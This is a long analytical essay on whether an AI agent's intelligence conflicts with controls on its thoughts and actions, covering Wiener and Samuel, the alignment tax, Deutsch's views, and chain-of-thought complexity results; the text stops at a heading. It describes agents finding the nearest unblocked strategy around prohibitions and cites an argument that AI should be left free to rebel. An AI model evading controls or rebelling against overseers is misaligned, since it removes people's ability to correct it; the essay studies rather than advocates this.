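# Whether an AI agent's intelligence and the control imposed on its thoughts and actions are in tension

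## What is the claimed tension between intelligence and control?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who build one usually want it to be intelligent, so that it can do work they can't do or would rather not do, but they also want to keep control of it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in the journal Science, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete control conflict.

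Wiener compared the problem to slavery, which he considered both cruel and self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is clever enough to help but also subservient, and Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example is the Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman. The philosopher must often have ended up directing his master instead of obeying him. Presumably he gains control without revolting, through the advice he is valued for, because a master who can't judge the advice has in effect handed over the decision. Wiener's analogy and his guess about ancient households are thin evidence, but they state the worry clearly. Wiener treated the moral question separately, and others have since taken it up. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025) that people should not design AI systems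 with human-like capacities to be safe and deferential, and must leave them free to rebel.

Wiener also wrote in his article that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who reacts to a wall after the car has hit it, and to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but can't stand because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. Similarly, a person with an off switch also needs to know when to press it. Wiener thought the problem arose even where machines did not exceed human intelligence in any way.

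### Samuel's reply

Wiener's article grew out of a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 that the press covered. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a later one in which IBM's experts reassured the public. One of those experts, Arthur Samuel, replied to Wiener in Science in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, produces only what people have put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

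Samuel was an awkward person to make this argument, because he had written the IBM checkers program that was Wiener's main example. He explained how it worked in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards to the move that left it best off against a sensible opponent. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. Besides the piece count, Samuel supplied 38 features, with 16 in use at any one time, but he did not set their weights or even specify whether each feature was good or bad to have. The program learned this by playing, adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its first score for a position and the score it got by looking further ahead. Over one series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel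 reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

So the program did acquire weights that nobody had put in, along with the ability to play better than its programmer. But Samuel had put in the goal, by fixing by hand the assumption that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had reversed that one sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving its pieces away. His reply to Wiener is right about the program's goal but misleading about its strategy.

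Later systems have weakened even the part of Samuel's argument that was right. His 1959 paper described two approaches to machine learning: training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, or organising a program by hand so that it could learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because it was practical at the time, but expected the first to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines. Today's language models come from the network approach. Developers choose the data, the training objective and the rewards, rather than a list of 38 features, and then test the model to find out what tendencies it has. It may still be possible to trace every one of those tendencies to some human choice, but that would not mean anyone intended them.

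Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that those who followed him were blaming the computer for man's failings. They disagreed less than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener's examples of failure don't require a machine with a will. In one, a bottle factory that aims at maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. In another, a war machine trained on war games wins by the games' scoring but loses the country. People supplied the purpose in both cases, and Wiener advised them to make quite sure it was the purpose they really had. But he rejected the inference, which he thought people were making, that because we made a machine we can interrupt or redirect it whenever we like.

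### Three arguments

The modern arguments use several terms that the checkers program helps explain. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For Samuel's program, this was roughly "take the move with the best score after looking ahead". An agent's *search space* is the set of ideas, plans or solutions it could in principle consider. In checkers this is the tree of possible moves, and Samuel put the number of choices in the full tree at around 10^40, so the program could examine only a tiny fraction of it. *Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts a system towards behaviour that earns more reward. A language model's search space is much less clearly defined than a checkers program's, and the model does part of its searching in a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer.

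*Control on thought* is any limit on what an agent may know, consider or write while reasoning. Developers can set such limits through training, the choice of data or a required format. *Control on action* limits what the agent may do, through permissions, filters, approval steps or isolation, without changing its reasoning.

Controlling what an agent may think about limits which plans it can choose, because it can choose only plans it has considered. Whoever forbids a class of ideas must do so before knowing which ideas future problems will require, and useful ideas are often closely related to dangerous ones. For example, a planner who may not think about how a disease spreads can't plan a vaccination campaign. A forbidden idea may also lead to a harmless one, so the agent can lose more than the censor intended. The physicist David Deutsch has taken this argument furthest, for minds that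 create new explanations.

Suppose instead that the developers leave the agent's reasoning alone and restrict only its actions. The agent still has its goal, and if it searches well, it will respond to a blocked plan by finding the next best one. Often this will be the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the most similar plan that the prohibition does not cover. If the developers prohibit that too, the agent will find another. A better reasoner finds gaps that its overseers never thought of, so in this case intelligence weakens control, much as Wiener imagined with the philosopher and his master.

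The argument about bodies concerns isolation. A cautious developer might let a powerful agent read and write text but do nothing else. Such an agent could learn words only through other words, as if from a dictionary. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol or internal state and what it refers to in the world. On this argument, an agent acquires grounding through *embodiment*, which means having sensors and effectors with which it perceives and changes its surroundings. A system that has read a million descriptions of ice but never touched any might have concepts that fit together but don't connect to the world, and it would make mistakes in situations the descriptions didn't cover. If this is right, isolation prevents an intelligent agent from developing, which is worse than restraining one. Embodiment comes in degrees, though, and a program that can run code and observe the result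 already has a little.

### Incompatible, costly or badly designed

People who accept one of these arguments can mean different things by "tension". They may mean that intelligence and control are logically incompatible, or that control reduces intelligence, perhaps only slightly. Or they may mean only that some badly designed controls reduce it, and that better ones might not.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to claiming that intelligence and control are incompatible. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. Another paper he co-wrote that year describes a conflict between control and something else people want from an AI system.

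In *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, Aliman, Elands and colleagues (2020) call control and value alignment, the match between a system's values and people's, "conjugate requirements", a formulation they describe as metaphorical. They argue that current kinds of AI systems are comparatively easy to control but understand too little to model human morality. A hypothetical system that could ask what it might have done, and why, would understand enough to share values with people. It would also be beyond control, because its behaviour would depend on knowledge it had not yet created. The argument relies heavily on understanding, though the stated tension is between control and value alignment rather than control and intelligence.

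In physics, the best-known conjugate quantities are a particle's position and momentum. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of their spreads, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2. That theorem relates exactly defined quantities, but nobody has a unit of control, or an inequality linking it to alignment or to intelligence. The metaphor is also an odd one for incompatibility, because the minimum is so small that a thrown baseball has, for practical purposes, both a definite position and a definite momentum. If intelligence and control were conjugate in that sense, people might still have a great deal of both. Wiener's word "complete" also allows for this.

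Yampolskiy's claim about control is narrower than it sounds. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version of the paper, analyses only what he takes to be the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program in its source code and control it fully, so control and intelligence as such are compatible. His claim is that full control becomes impossible somewhere above that level. By "full" he means 100 percent safe, on the ground that partial safety does not count when human survival is at stake. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, which he wrote for general readers, describes a trade-off between human control and machine autonomy, with "some sort of equilibrium" as the best available outcome.

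Safety researchers who think in terms of prices sometimes picture a tradeoff dial, with "safer but less capable" at one end and "more capable but less safe" at the other. At least four such dials turn up in almost any project:

- Testing before release catches some problems, and uses staff, time and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Some testing pays for itself, because developers learn how their system behaves. Beyond that point, more of it buys only safety.
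- An agent that has to wait for people to understand and approve its plans works more slowly, and it can't carry out a plan that nobody is able to follow.
- Unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers let an agent do more. They also make a failure harder to reverse.
- An agent that keeps to the letter and spirit of every law and custom will pass up some actions that would have turned out very well.

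Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to keep up. This is a question of how much human approval a machine needs before it acts, since people can keep up with a fast machine if they are willing to make it wait.

Four examples don't prove that every safe design has a dial, so it is better to consider what a project without one would look like. In the case of testing, further tests would have no value. This could be because the system hides its faults from any test, but then the choice of whether to release the system at all would still be a dial. It could also be because the developers are already certain that the system is safe, but it is hard to imagine careful developers reaching that point soon.

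The *alignment tax* is what developers give up in capability, time or money to make a system safe, compared with the best unsafe version. Developers should ask whether a proposed control's tax is finite or infinite. It is infinite if an unsafe system could devise and carry out plans that the safe one could not, no matter how much extra time, money and computing power the safe one had. Extra resources can make up for a finite tax, but an infinite tax limits what the safe system can ever do. That limit may be tolerable if it is high enough, for example if the safe system could still do better-than-human research on AI safety and so help make its successors safe. Developers should abandon a proposal if its tax is infinite and the limit is too low for that.

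If control reduces an agent's capability by a finite amount, the size of that loss matters mostly because people can choose capability over control. Companies in a race, or researchers desperate to cure a disease, have reasons to do so, and a loss of 0.1 percent will meet less resistance than one of 80 percent. But a regulator who wants to enforce a level of control also needs to check it from outside, and might reasonably prefer a method that outsiders can inspect, even if it reduces capability somewhat more than one they can't.

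The mildest view is that control makes an agent less intelligent only under particular designs. Yampolskiy gives an example, though he uses it to distinguish kinds of control. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. A car that pulled over at the next safe place would be more intelligent, and most passengers would say it had followed the order better too. Similarly, a crude filter that blocks every message containing the word "kill" will stop a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, but let through a poisoner who words the question differently. Replacing that filter could make the system both safer and more useful, which would be impossible if every gain in safety required a loss of usefulness.

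### What would tell these readings apart

The claim that intelligence and control are incompatible covers every possible design, so only a proof could establish it, and the proof would need a definition of control that did not already assume the answer. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." A long run of broken controls supports impossibility only in the second sense. One capable system under full control would refute the claim at that level of capability, but the claim could still hold for stronger systems.

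Losses in performance are easier to study, because researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without a control and compare the results. The *safety tax*, the part of the alignment tax that shows up as a drop in reasoning accuracy after safety training, is measured this way. This measurement alone can't show whether any control would have reduced accuracy as much or whether the developers chose a poor one. To find out, researchers have to compare several controls that give equal protection, since otherwise the one with the smallest loss may simply protect the least. If one of them gives the same protection with no loss, the original loss came from the control's design. If losses shrink as methods improve and then level off above zero, some loss probably comes with any control. Researchers can then test whether the tax is finite by giving the controlled model more time and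 computing power. If the model catches up, the control only slowed it down.

Testing the argument about bodies requires a different comparison, between systems that learned only from text and systems with sensors and effectors, on tasks whose answers are not already in the text. If the text-only systems do as well, isolation has not deprived them of the understanding those tasks require.

Short of a proof, the strongest evidence for incompatibility would be a trend across generations of models. If the tax for a fixed level of protection rises as models become more capable, or if stronger models get around the same restrictions more often than weaker ones did, the tax may be finite today but eventually become too high to accept. If the tax falls as models improve, perhaps because more intelligent systems better understand what a restriction is for, then Wiener's example of the philosopher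 is a poor guide to machines.

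## Does restricting an agent's ideas make it less intelligent?

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that restricting the ideas of any agent with general intelligence makes it less intelligent. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that a mind can't do what makes it generally intelligent if it is closed to some ideas in advance or tied to a goal that somebody else has fixed. This is a stronger claim than that a forbidden idea might have been useful.

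### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Bayesian updating can't replace the guessing, because it only uses evidence to revise the probabilities of hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. Deutsch believes there is just one basic way to create explanations. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can think in this sense, would therefore have to guess and criticise too.

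Deutsch accepts that the space of ideas is far too large to search exhaustively. But he argues that a thinker's goals are also ideas, which the thinker invents, criticises and replaces during the search. An alchemist who starts out trying to make gold may end up wanting to know what metals are made of. Because the goal can change, nobody can know at the outset which ideas are safe to discard. "To an AGI, the whole space of ideas must be open", he writes, and the program must choose what to consider by its own methods and criteria.

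Deutsch concedes that narrower programs can be better ones. A chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and he writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention to fewer branches, though faster computers helped too. That works because the goal of chess never changes. A general intelligence could take up chess and get good at it, but it could also decide in mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch thinks a chess program can play chess precisely because it can't have such ideas.

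Deutsch's evidence comes from prehistory. He argues that early humans could already innovate, but their way of life hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures trained children so thoroughly in obedience that, as adults, they couldn't bring themselves to try anything new. However, he infers the training from the stagnation, which could have other causes. Small, scattered groups without writing may have kept losing what they learned. In a footnote, Deutsch rejects population size as the main factor because ancient Athens achieved far more than its size would suggest. But Athens is a poor comparison because it had writing and trade.

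Deutsch gave a better reason for keeping ideas open in an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024). Biological evolution can reach a new design only through a series of small changes, each of which has to leave a living organism. People can use explanations to skip the intermediate steps. An engineer can propose a new tail for an aeroplane and then criticise the proposal without building all the intermediate aeroplanes, most of which wouldn't fly. If Deutsch is right, an overseer who inspects every intermediate thought and stops the agent whenever one looks unacceptable puts it under a limit like evolution's, because the agent can then reach an idea only if every step towards it looks acceptable.

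### Why a smaller space can be easier to search

A simple mathematical argument supports Deutsch's view by showing that removing options never improves the best one. Let A be the set of all possible plans, S the subset that an agent may consider, and f(x) how good plan x is. Every plan in S is also in A, so the maximum of f over S can't exceed the maximum of f over A.

But this compares the best plans that exist, and an agent may not find the best one. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 plans would work, and that the agent has time to examine 100 of them, picked at random. Each good plan has a 1% chance of being examined, so the agent finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Now suppose a developer rules out 9,000 of the plans, including 5 of the good ones. The agent can now examine a tenth of the remaining plans, so its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%,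 even though half of the good plans are gone.

The ban helped because it removed a smaller share of the good plans than of the bad ones. A ban that removed 90% of both would have made almost no difference, and a ban on a dangerous subject could easily remove a larger share of the good plans. The ban also helped because the agent was a weak searcher. An agent that could examine all 10,000 plans would find the best one unaided, so the ban could only hurt its performance. This gives some reason to expect restrictions on ideas to hurt performance more as agents get better at searching.

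Chess programs do even better than this, because a method called *alpha-beta pruning* lets them discard most continuations without making their choice of move any worse. Suppose a program has established that move A leaves the game level, and then finds a reply to move B that wins the opponent a rook. The opponent has 34 other replies to B, but the program can skip them, because the opponent can always choose to take the rook. The program drops B and goes on to the next move.

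With 35 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means evaluating 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. If the program looks at the best moves first, alpha-beta reduces this to 35^2 + 35^2 − 1 = 2,449, or about one position in 600, and the program still chooses the same move. It can use the time saved to look about twice as far ahead. But if it looks at the worst moves first, it may save nothing, so the method works best for a program that can already judge fairly well which moves are good.

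Most strong chess programs also take a risk by searching unpromising moves only shallowly, then searching a move more deeply if it turns out better than expected. They sometimes miss a brilliant move that looks bad at first, but they gain more from searching the other moves more deeply than they lose.

All of this supports Deutsch's concession about chess, but it supports censorship much less. Alpha-beta discards a line of play after showing that it can't affect the decision. A developer forbids a topic because it is dangerous, whether or not it would have helped. An agent under a fixed ban also can't return to a forbidden idea the way a chess program can return to a move it has neglected.

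Learning also requires some narrowing of the possible hypotheses. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner can't generalize beyond the examples it has seen unless it has a bias, meaning some basis other than the data for preferring one hypothesis to another.

For example, suppose objects are red or green, round or square, and large or small. There are 8 kinds of object, and so 2^8 = 256 possible rules about which kinds belong to some category. A teacher shows the learner that red round objects of both sizes belong, while the large red square and the large green round one don't. Sixteen of the 256 rules fit these four examples. For each of the other four kinds, eight of those rules include it and eight leave it out, so the learner can only guess. But if the learner may consider only rules that list required features,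 such as "small and square", it starts with 27 rules. Only "red and round" fits the examples, so the learner can classify all eight kinds.

The learner gained this ability by giving up 229 hypotheses, and it will make errors if the true rule is one of them. If the true rule is "red and round, or green and small", the learner can't express it and will misclassify the small green objects.

Deutsch could accept most of this. He objects to limits that the thinker can't revise, but a bias can be a preference instead of a prohibition. A learner that tries simple rules before complicated ones can also generalise, while all 256 rules remain available, and it can revise that preference if it keeps failing. In practice, a preference may differ less from a prohibition than this suggests, because an agent with limited time never tries the ideas far down its list.

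### The best program for a limited machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define good behaviour for an agent in a way that accounts for its limited computation. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected value, but working out which action that is takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the right answer. They consider this standard of little practical use, since a chess program could meet it and still take 10^50 times too long to move.

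Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. Given a machine M and an environment E, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best in E out of L_M, the set of all programs that can run on M. That program will normally leave most ideas unexamined, but no other program on the same machine would do better in E.

The subset argument also applies to programs. If developers impose a rule that excludes some of the programs in L_M, the best remaining program can't beat the best one overall, though it can match it if the best program would have obeyed the rule anyway. So even though good agents narrow their own search, a restriction imposed for some other reason can still leave developers with a worse program. But developers can't examine every program either, and a restriction might help them find a good one, just as it helped the agent with 10,000 plans.

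Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. A restricted agent that met this standard would have a finite alignment tax, because enough extra computing power would make up for the ideas it couldn't consider. An agent whose restrictions ruled out every solution to some problem would not meet the standard, no matter how fast its machine was.

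### When a ban removes the solution

Whether a ban rules out every solution depends partly on how long the solutions are, because forbidding one essential step rules out the whole solution. Suppose a developer's ban gives each step an independent 2% chance of being forbidden. A solution with 50 steps then remains available with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the problem has five independent solutions of that length, the chance that at least one remains available is 1 − (1 − 0.364)^5, or about 90%.

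The same ban rules out a larger share of solutions when problems are longer. A 200-step solution avoids every banned step less than 2% of the time, so an agent with five such solutions has only about an 8% chance that at least one is allowed. It would need around 130 independent solutions to get back to 90%. A ban that hardly matters for today's tasks could therefore severely limit an agent that takes on longer ones, unless the agent can find ways around individual banned steps.

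Five plans for ending an epidemic aren't independent if they all rely on knowing how the disease spreads. A ban on that one subject would remove all five, so having five plans is hardly better than having one.

Nobody knows how many different solutions a hard problem usually has. The Pythagorean theorem has hundreds of proofs, but people have been collecting them for more than two thousand years. Some recent evidence comes from November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-produced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that the techniques in the two papers looked similar to him. Both use a kind of compression followed by diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". If he is right, a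 ban on either step might have stopped both systems, and it would be a mistake to count the proofs as two independent solutions.

The proofs also illustrate how hard it is to predict which ideas a problem will need. Mathematicians had developed geometric complexity theory to attack a question that these proofs answer, but neither paper uses it. A committee asked in 2025 to list the ideas an AI system would need for VP ≠ VNP would very likely have included that theory and might well have left out the ideas that worked. No safety rule would forbid diagonalization, though. The example supports Deutsch's point that useful ideas are unpredictable, but it isn't evidence of how often they are also dangerous.

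### Can anyone prove what a program will never think?

Deutsch also writes that nobody could examine an AGI program's starting state and prove "what it won't eventually think". They would have to run it. If controlling an agent's thoughts required such a proof, nobody could control an AGI's thoughts.

The nearest mathematical result is a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, if the property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. No general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

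A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose someone had a method for deciding whether any given program ever prints 7. Take a program P, and build a new program that runs P silently and prints 7 if P halts. The new program prints 7 exactly when P halts, so the method would also decide whether P halts. Turing had already proved that no method can do this for every program, so the method for detecting 7s can't exist. The same argument works if we replace "prints 7" with "considers idea X", provided that "considers idea X" can be defined precisely.

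Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it's easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print 7. Engineers also prove things about useful programs. In 2009, a group in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They didn't need a method that works for every program, because they could write theirs with the proof in mind. Developers of an AI agent can also choose which program they build.

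Deutsch's claim therefore doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, but it is nearly true by definition for the programs he has in mind. If an AGI must be open to every idea, then a program proven never to consider some idea X isn't an AGI. But this doesn't establish the point in dispute, which is whether a program must be open to every idea to be highly intelligent. Running the program wouldn't settle the matter either, because a run would show only what the program has thought so far.

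In the 2024 interview, Deutsch said that we can't prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, because "You can't prove something about something that you can't define." That seems right, and it also applies to his own claim, so his claim is best read as a conjecture.

Nobody has precisely defined what it would mean for a large neural network to consider an idea, such as a way of deceiving its users. Networks can represent the same idea in many forms, and a proof that a network cannot consider it would have to cover all of them. But developers may not need such a proof, because making a thought rare is useful even if it remains possible. This would not satisfy a standard like Yampolskiy's, which counts anything short of 100 percent safety as failure.

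### Evidence and objections from human minds

People are the only general intelligences on which psychologists have run many experiments with constraints, and the results suggest that more freedom doesn't always produce better ideas. Catrinel Haught-Tromp's *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (2017) found that people wrote more creative short rhymes for greeting cards when they had to include a given noun. This is probably because people with complete freedom choose the most familiar idea, and the noun forces them to find another. *Creativity and Innovation Under Constraints* (2019), a review of 145 studies by Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, concluded that moderate constraint tends to help, while too much is stifling.

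Who sets the constraint may also matter. In a study by Teresa Amabile and Judith Gitomer (1984), children who chose their own materials made more creative collages than children whose materials were chosen by an experimenter. That fits Deutsch's view that a thinker should choose its own methods.

Most of this research, though, is about materials, deadlines and required elements rather than forbidden thoughts. Someone who has to include the word "umbrella" in a birthday rhyme can still think about anything while writing it. So the experiments are better evidence about the effects of setting a demanding task than about the effects of restricting what someone can think.

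The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has objected to the idea that giving an AGI its values amounts to enslaving it. He was replying to a reader in the comments on the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), who had quoted Elliot Temple, a defender of Deutsch's philosophy. Temple had called such an AGI a slave under mind control, and had written that any limit on a universal mind will have workarounds unless it removes nearly all of the mind's functionality.

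Häggström replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also imply that parents who succeed in raising children to share their values have enslaved them. He also saw little sense in asking whether a goal is really an agent's own. People get their goals from genes, upbringing and everything else that has influenced them, and they are still doing what they want when they pursue those goals. When the reader asked whether an AGI that shares our values could think anything a human can, he said it could, because that is what makes it an AGI.

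Deutsch would probably mind the comparison with children less than Häggström expects. In the 2024 interview he criticised schools for suppressing creativity by instilling obedience, and argued that if they ever fully succeeded, no further improvement would be possible. But he also said that people make progress anyway, by finding ways around everything that obstructs them. This concession is awkward for him, because if people who grew up with rewards, punishments and compulsory lessons still produced modern science, then minds can remain creative under a good deal of imposed direction.

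In his last answer, Häggström distinguishes having a fixed goal from having a closed set of ideas, which Deutsch's argument treats as the same thing. An agent could consider any goal while still acting on the one its developers gave it, just as a defence lawyer can work out the prosecution's entire case without wanting the prosecution to win. The premise that goals are ideas implies that a thinker should be able to think about goals, but not that it must be free to adopt any of them.

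Deutsch could reply that goals guide attention, so an agent with an unchangeable goal will neglect ideas that are useful only for a different goal. That is plausible for a narrow goal like winning at chess, but much less so for a broad one like solving whatever problems people bring, because almost any idea could help with that.

### A test of Deutsch's prediction

Deutsch predicted in 2019 that to create AGI, AI researchers would have to give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it", although the technique was useful for other purposes. Developers still train language models this way, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, so these models are built very differently from how Deutsch thought AGI would have to be.

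On 23 November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solved a problem that had been open for decades. In a network where every link has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Computer scientists already had a fast method that relied on randomness. They wanted one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to Aaronson, the best method without randomness took time proportional to n·α(n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The remaining gap hardly mattered in practice, but it was difficult to close. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

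Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual input from people. The AI was 6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI had released to its customers. The three then checked the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

This is strong evidence against one reading of Deutsch, that a system trained to meet an objective can only choose among ideas that people have already had. An earlier AI-produced proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, also counts against it. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that result for most of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help,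 so Deutsch might say that it's a solution without an explanation. That defence is weaker for the spanning-tree algorithm, which people managed to simplify and clarify.

A fixed objective mostly doesn't confine a language model's ideas the way it confines a chess program's, although Deutsch seems to have assumed that it confines programs in general. Predicting text is a fixed, testable objective, but to do it well a model has to learn ideas about nearly everything people write about. Later training may narrow the range of what the model tends to produce, but that range starts out very wide.

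Mathematics is a favourable case for objective-based training, because a computer can check a proof. Deutsch's argument is mainly about explanations, for which he thinks no such test exists. The spanning-tree result also doesn't show how restrictions on ideas affect a model's intelligence, because the subjects that companies generally train released models to avoid, such as building weapons, have nothing to do with spanning trees, and Khanna and colleagues had no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Their result does show that a model can still have original ideas after being trained towards objectives its developers chose, along with whatever restrictions OpenAI applied.

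Deutsch now puts more weight on choosing goals. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that could solve quantum gravity (reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", as quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

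VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems had helped produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity by November 2026, but that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Some of these researchers intend to keep it that way. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, and wants them to ask instead what they want to happen.

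The part of Deutsch's prediction about choosing goals hasn't had a fair test, because companies build these systems to work on the problems that people give them. If 6.2 Astra had dropped the spanning-tree problem for one it chose itself, Deutsch might have seen that as a sign of general intelligence, but its users would probably have seen it as a fault.

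## Does limiting written reasoning reduce what a model can solve?

A language model does part of its reasoning in writing, so developers who limit what it writes may also limit what it can work out. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the words in parallel but depends on the results of the layer below. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can therefore do only about 100 rounds of work in sequence, however long the question is. A model that writes notes first runs through all its layers again for every new token (a word or piece of a word), and each run can build on the notes so far.

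### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Suppose someone hides five different objects under five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. Keeping track of the objects is tedious but easy for anyone who writes down the new order after each swap. If the order is apple, button, coin, die, egg and the first and last cups change places, the next line is egg, button, coin, die, apple. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so a model that is allowed to write can track the objects in the same way.

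A model that has to answer at once needs a shortcut. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the model could combine the thousand swaps in pairs, combine the 500 results in pairs, and continue until only one rearrangement is left. That takes ten rounds, since 2^10 = 1,024, so a model with 100 layers might well manage a thousand swaps. But each doubling of the number of swaps adds a round while the number of layers stays the same, so this shortcut eventually fails.

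The cups problem probably has no fixed-depth solution. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve it at every length, provided that two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, really differ. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the pairing method requires. The proof relies on a 1986 theorem by David Barrington, which shows how to convert any problem in NC1 into a question about rearranging five objects. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore solve everything in NC1 at fixed depth, which complexity theorists widely believe is impossible. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*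 (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC0.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) points out that the problem in the cups example can also arise when tracking chess moves and evaluating code.

Writing intermediate steps removes the limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, because it can write down each gate's output in turn and look it up later. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. It also allows different weights for each input length.

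Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered at once mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers, while models that wrote out the running result learned the task. A third group received the same running results as training signals but couldn't write them down before answering, and did much worse than the models that wrote. Since the third group had the same information to learn from as the models that wrote, the advantage came from the writing itself.

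Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed how the number of reasoning steps a model writes affects which problems it can solve. If n is the length of the input, allowing steps proportional to log n adds little. Steps proportional to n are enough for any task that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 possible orders of five objects. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). The results about what a model can solve assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens), a slightly modified network design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text.

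A severe limit on the length of written reasoning can restrict what a model can solve almost as much as a ban. For a thousand swaps, log₂ n is about 10, and ten yes-or-no notes have only 1,024 possible combinations. Li and colleagues show that a circuit of fixed depth could try every combination in parallel and keep the consistent one, so notes this short don't let the model solve problems that a fixed-depth circuit can't.

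If TC0 and NC1 differ, banning written steps therefore has an infinite alignment tax for a fixed-depth model on the cups problem, because a faster computer doesn't give the model more layers. Developers could build a deeper model if they knew how long the problems would get. An agent allowed to run code could also write a short program to track the cups, so limiting its reasoning might reduce what it can solve by less than the theorem suggests.

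### Required formats

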